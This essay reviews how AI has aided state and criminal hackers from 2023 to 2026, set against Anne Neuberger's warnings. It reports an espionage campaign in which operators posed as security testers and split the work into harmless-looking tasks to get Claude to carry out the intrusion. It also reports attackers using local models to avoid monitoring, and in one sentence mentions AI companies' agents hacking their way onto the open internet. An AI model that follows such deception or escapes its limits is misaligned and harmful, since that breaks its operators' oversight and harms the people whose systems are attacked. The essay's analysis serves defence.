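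According to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter*, Kimsuky used local tools partly to evade monitoring. When a model runs on the hackers' own machine, no AI company receives the prompts or can close an account. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can see misuse only of their own services, so their reports probably miss the attackers who take the most care to hide. Emerald Sleet's low ranking may partly reflect this, although Microsoft can also observe attacks on its customers' computers.

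North Korean hackers have also started to attack through their victims' AI tools. In November 2026 Google described a suspected North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, that broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reported that the group combined AI-assisted deception with abuse of the victims' coding assistants. It altered developer settings to install a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). Coding assistants are a valuable target because they can often run commands on a programmer's computer, and in this case the AI helped to deliver the malware.

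### AI agents that carry out the break-in

In March 2026 Microsoft said that attackers' use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, was still at an early, experimental stage and that it had not seen such use at scale. ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission, came out in July. One set of agents in ARTEX divides an attack into steps and another carries them out (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*). IntelFusions reported that two North Korean groups were using it by late October. In the title of its November update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google said that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

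Criminals also used ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that Storm-3358, a group that attacks for money, had been using it against financial organisations since October. Faisal calls all the users state-backed hackers in his headline and opening, but includes Storm-3358 in his list of six groups. His article therefore blurs the distinction between states and criminals, much as happened in 2023.

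Some intruders using ARTEX gained privileged access (control that ordinary users do not have) within minutes of their first probe. Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques. On 1 December, Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, described another AI-assisted framework that had sped up server break-ins. These reports concern break-ins rather than writing malware, but Neuberger had also warned in 2023 that AI could accelerate "conducting of cyber attacks".

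### Speed, skill and scale

Neuberger was right, and early, to warn that AI helps hackers write malware faster. Her October 2023 wording matched what Microsoft and OpenAI published four months later, but her firmer claim that November went further than the public evidence, which until 2025 showed hackers getting help with fairly ordinary tasks. As of late 2026, her claim is plainly true, although nobody has published a good measurement of how much time AI saves a malware author.

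Neuberger's warnings, if anything, understated how much AI could help unskilled attackers. She spoke mainly of attackers doing familiar things faster, but the ransomware seller apparently could not have done the work at all without AI. By September 2026, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

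Scale is the hardest thing to judge. Microsoft and OpenAI described one North Korean group in 2024, Google counted at least nine in 2025 and Microsoft ranked eight in 2026, but these numbers depend on whom each company was watching and how it divides hackers into groups. The 2024 report presented only a sample. The share of all malware attacks in which AI made a difference would be a better measure, but none of the companies has published it.

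## Finding vulnerabilities: China and the contest between attackers and defenders

An attacker who cannot trick anyone needs a vulnerability to get in. AI's effect is harder to judge here than with phishing or malware, because defenders also look for flaws, and a tool that can find the dangerous line among a million lines of code helps whoever uses it.

Once a flaw is found, the software's maker must write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it, and then every customer must install it. A hospital may delay this for months because it cannot easily shut down its systems. An attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. So finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also write and install the fixes faster.

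Attackers also have more work to do after finding a flaw. Finding one might mean noticing that a program accepts more text than it has room for in memory. Writing an exploit means working out exactly which text gives the attacker control of the machine, when most would crash it. The exploit is only one step of an intrusion. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, and people who argue about AI and hacking often confuse them.

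### "One step ahead"

In November 2023, Neuberger told a CSIS audience that AI was already speeding up the search for flaws. She said defenders should aim for "at best being a step ahead", but admitted that in reality they would be close behind, "nipping at the heels". This was more realistic than her Singapore briefing two weeks earlier, when she had said only that they must be one step ahead. If defenders are going to be slightly behind, some attacks will succeed, and organisations need to be able to recover. She made the case for recovery separately at the CSIS event, saying ransomware negotiators had told the government that companies with good backups recovered in days, while those that paid for a decryption tool took weeks.

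Neuberger had several ways of using AI to catch up. The best known was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that the White House launched in August 2023. Biden's executive order on AI that October added two projects to find and fix vulnerabilities with AI, one at the Pentagon and one at the Department of Homeland Security. Neuberger said the government would then expand them. Axios reported that by the time she left office, Donald Trump had promised to rescind the order.

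She also hoped that AI would help programmers write secure code from the start. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that her daughter had just finished a computer science degree with less teaching on security than one would have hoped. Preventing flaws is the most attractive of her ideas, because nobody then has to find and patch them. It is also the slowest, since hospitals and water companies will be running today's software for years. From autumn 2023, the government also required companies selling it critical software to prove that they followed a federal standard for secure development.

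Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, was more optimistic than Neuberger about the near term. At the RSA Conference in May 2024 he said he believed AI would help defence more than offence, according to IT Brew's *RSA 2024* (2024). He argued that defenders had too much data and too few people, and could apply AI to those problems in ways attackers could not. His answer about the long term was "No idea". Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud similarly argued that defenders know far more about how their own networks work. This is a good argument about spotting intruders, but it is weaker for flaws in open-source software, whose code attackers can read just as easily.

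### What the DARPA contest found

The contest's final, in August 2025, was a fairly direct test of Neuberger's hopes. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours on open-source software of the kind that critical infrastructure uses. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

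Most of the systems searched for flaws by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, while language models read the code and suggested where to look. The systems fed the results of each method into the other. When a system had an input that caused a crash, a model wrote a repair. The system then rebuilt the program, tried the input again and usually ran the project's own tests to check that everything else still worked. A working repair earned three to six points, while proof of a flaw earned one or two.

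The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new but modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

| | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (63) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws in C code | 6 | 0 |
| Real flaws in Java code | 12 | 11 |

The totals come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and CyberScoop reported that all 11 repairs of real flaws were in Java. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. In the final they found 86 percent and repaired 68 percent. (DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 and 80 percent of the 54 that teams found.)

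This is a big improvement, and teams took only 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. But the totals combine seven systems, and a company that installed just one should expect weaker results. Even together, the seven systems left 20 of the 63 planted flaws unrepaired.

Bad repairs were also a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that most teams' repairs were right more than 75 percent of the time, but two teams had rates of 32 and 23 percent, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid repairs on a few tasks. Volunteers who maintain free software would not welcome such submissions. However, several systems crashed or stalled partway through, probably for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space, so the results may understate what the same methods could do with better engineering.

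DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous to the systems because companies pay bounties only for flaws, while the $152 is an average over tasks and excludes the two years spent building the systems. Still, the cost is low enough that it should not stop a large software maker from trying.

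The contest did not test whether anyone would install the patches, the step where defenders are slowest. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems so that anyone could use them. Attackers can download them too, though they would have to write their own exploits.

### Volt Typhoon and Chinese access to infrastructure

Neuberger's warnings about China in these years were mostly about threats to critical infrastructure rather than AI. In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against critical infrastructure in Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific. Microsoft thought it could lay the groundwork for cutting communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. When CyberScoop asked Neuberger the next month whether that was right, she said it was "always hard to know intentions". But she distinguished spying from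 preparing to disrupt essential services, and said the government was "incredibly focused" on the second. By February 2024 she was much more willing to infer Chinese hackers' intentions, arguing in Munich that they could hardly be in water systems to spy.

Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations that China's hacking programme was part of a national strategy that included potentially disrupting infrastructure during a conflict. She said China was also better than the US at defending itself, because it can spot foreign hackers while monitoring its own networks for domestic surveillance. The US government does not monitor Americans' communications this way, so it depends on private companies to notice intruders.

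Neuberger did not say in either discussion that the Chinese hackers used AI. When David Sanger of the New York Times asked whether removing Chinese code would just teach the hackers to hide better, she replied with a favourite phrase, "we expect defense to be one step ahead of offense". She was talking about finding intruders, and AI had not yet come up.

Chinese hackers were trying language models by then. Two of the five groups in Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 report were Chinese. But Neuberger kept her two warnings separate even after she left office. In The Record's February 2025 interview, *Anne Neuberger on AI*, she was asked directly about foreign AI models and attacks on American infrastructure, and she answered with a general point about countries and criminals. When she talked about China's use of AI, her examples were military planning and facial recognition trained on images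 from Chinese-made cameras around the world.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Seven months after that interview, a single case matched both warnings. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning victims.

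Human operators picked the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tested ways in, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it took. It stopped at a few points for a person to approve the next step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

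AI ran most of an intrusion in this case, which goes well beyond the faster work that Neuberger had warned of. The case offers less evidence about finding unknown flaws, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security tools and put their own effort into connecting them. Claude also made basic mistakes. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

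Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to trust than others. It could read the requests, so it is in a good position to describe what Claude did, but it gave outsiders very little to check. It named no victims, did not explain why it thought the group was Chinese or state-sponsored, and published none of the network addresses or file signatures that other security teams could use to look for the same intruders. The figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share of the work is an estimate from the pace and volume of requests, and Anthropic did not publish the calculation. The figure also doesn't measure importance, since a person who spends ten minutes choosing the target and approving the break-in has still made the decisions that matter most. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it argued that the campaign made Claude crucial for defence.

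### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure their own software. Those organisations came about as close as anyone has to Neuberger's "one step ahead", because they could look for flaws with a tool that most attackers did not have.

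The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in exploitation. On an index combining about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

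Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so the increase does not show how much better AI models had become at finding them. Testing that would require giving an older model the same budget, and Epoch AI found no public test of that kind.

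The best natural experiment came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. That seems right, although so many people have checked curl that there may not have been much left to find.

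Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage for defenders might be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both follow partly from its skill at writing exploits, the ability that worries people most, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Somebody has to check every report, so this could save defenders a lot of time.

The evidence on whole intrusions is thinner. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Epoch AI noted that the model completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, when no other model had completed it once. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Anthropic's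 next model in the series, Mythos 5, followed in June and was modestly better.

### How urgent is it?

On 22 June 2026 the heads of cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint warning about AI. One of them held Neuberger's old job, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate. They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence. Neuberger had never given a date for this, but they wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

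The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, disconnect systems that do not need to be online and practise recovering from a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They also told defenders to use AI themselves.

More than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, issued an open letter on 27 August, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". The letter asked AI companies to give poorly funded defenders access to models, money and practical help. Where essential services cannot install a repair without shutting down, it asked them to protect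 those systems in other ways. The companies behind the letter make the models that create the problem and sell the ones they recommend as part of the solution. They may still be right, and the Five Eyes agencies, which have nothing to sell, had said much the same two months earlier.

Other experts thought the alarm had gone too far. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, after a run of incidents in which AI companies' own agents had hacked their way onto the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies could monitor their agents and limit what they were allowed to do, though the agents would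 lose some speed and ability.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the sharpest criticism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police.

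These critics were mostly answering claims about AI that acts on its own, so they do not really contradict the Five Eyes agencies, who were worried about people attacking with AI. Both camps recommend similar measures, based on established security practice. It is less clear whether organisations that have neglected this practice for twenty years will now adopt it in a few months. Neuberger's experience is mildly encouraging. She told Axios in January 2025 that all US pipelines met the basic security requirements the government had introduced after the 2021 Colonial attack. But only 70 percent of railways and 60 percent of airports met their own newer requirements, even though the government could enforce those rules.

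### Neuberger's views since leaving office

Neuberger has since taken advisory roles at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, and at Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Both could profit if organisations buy more AI for defence, though she was recommending it long before she took these roles.

Neuberger made her clearest comparison of attackers and defenders in a February 2025 interview with The Record. She said AI "definitely accelerates" several steps of an attack, including finding vulnerabilities in code and seeing where a target is weak. She also said that attacking was much easier than defending, and for that reason thought AI could make a bigger difference to defenders if they adopted it quickly. This reasoning is a little loose, because being far behind gives defenders room to improve but does not show that AI will help them more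 than it helps attackers. Schneier did give a reason why it might. Her condition about speed is easier to justify, because AI cannot help defenders until they use it.

Neuberger thought the government was often more ready to use advanced technology for its own missions than to defend against an adversary's use of it. She wanted officials to try policies sooner, explain them, and then pause to see what worked, rather than deliberate until they had a perfect plan. The DARPA contest is a fair example of the problem. It took two years from launch to final results, and only eight months later Anthropic had a model it was unwilling to release to the public.
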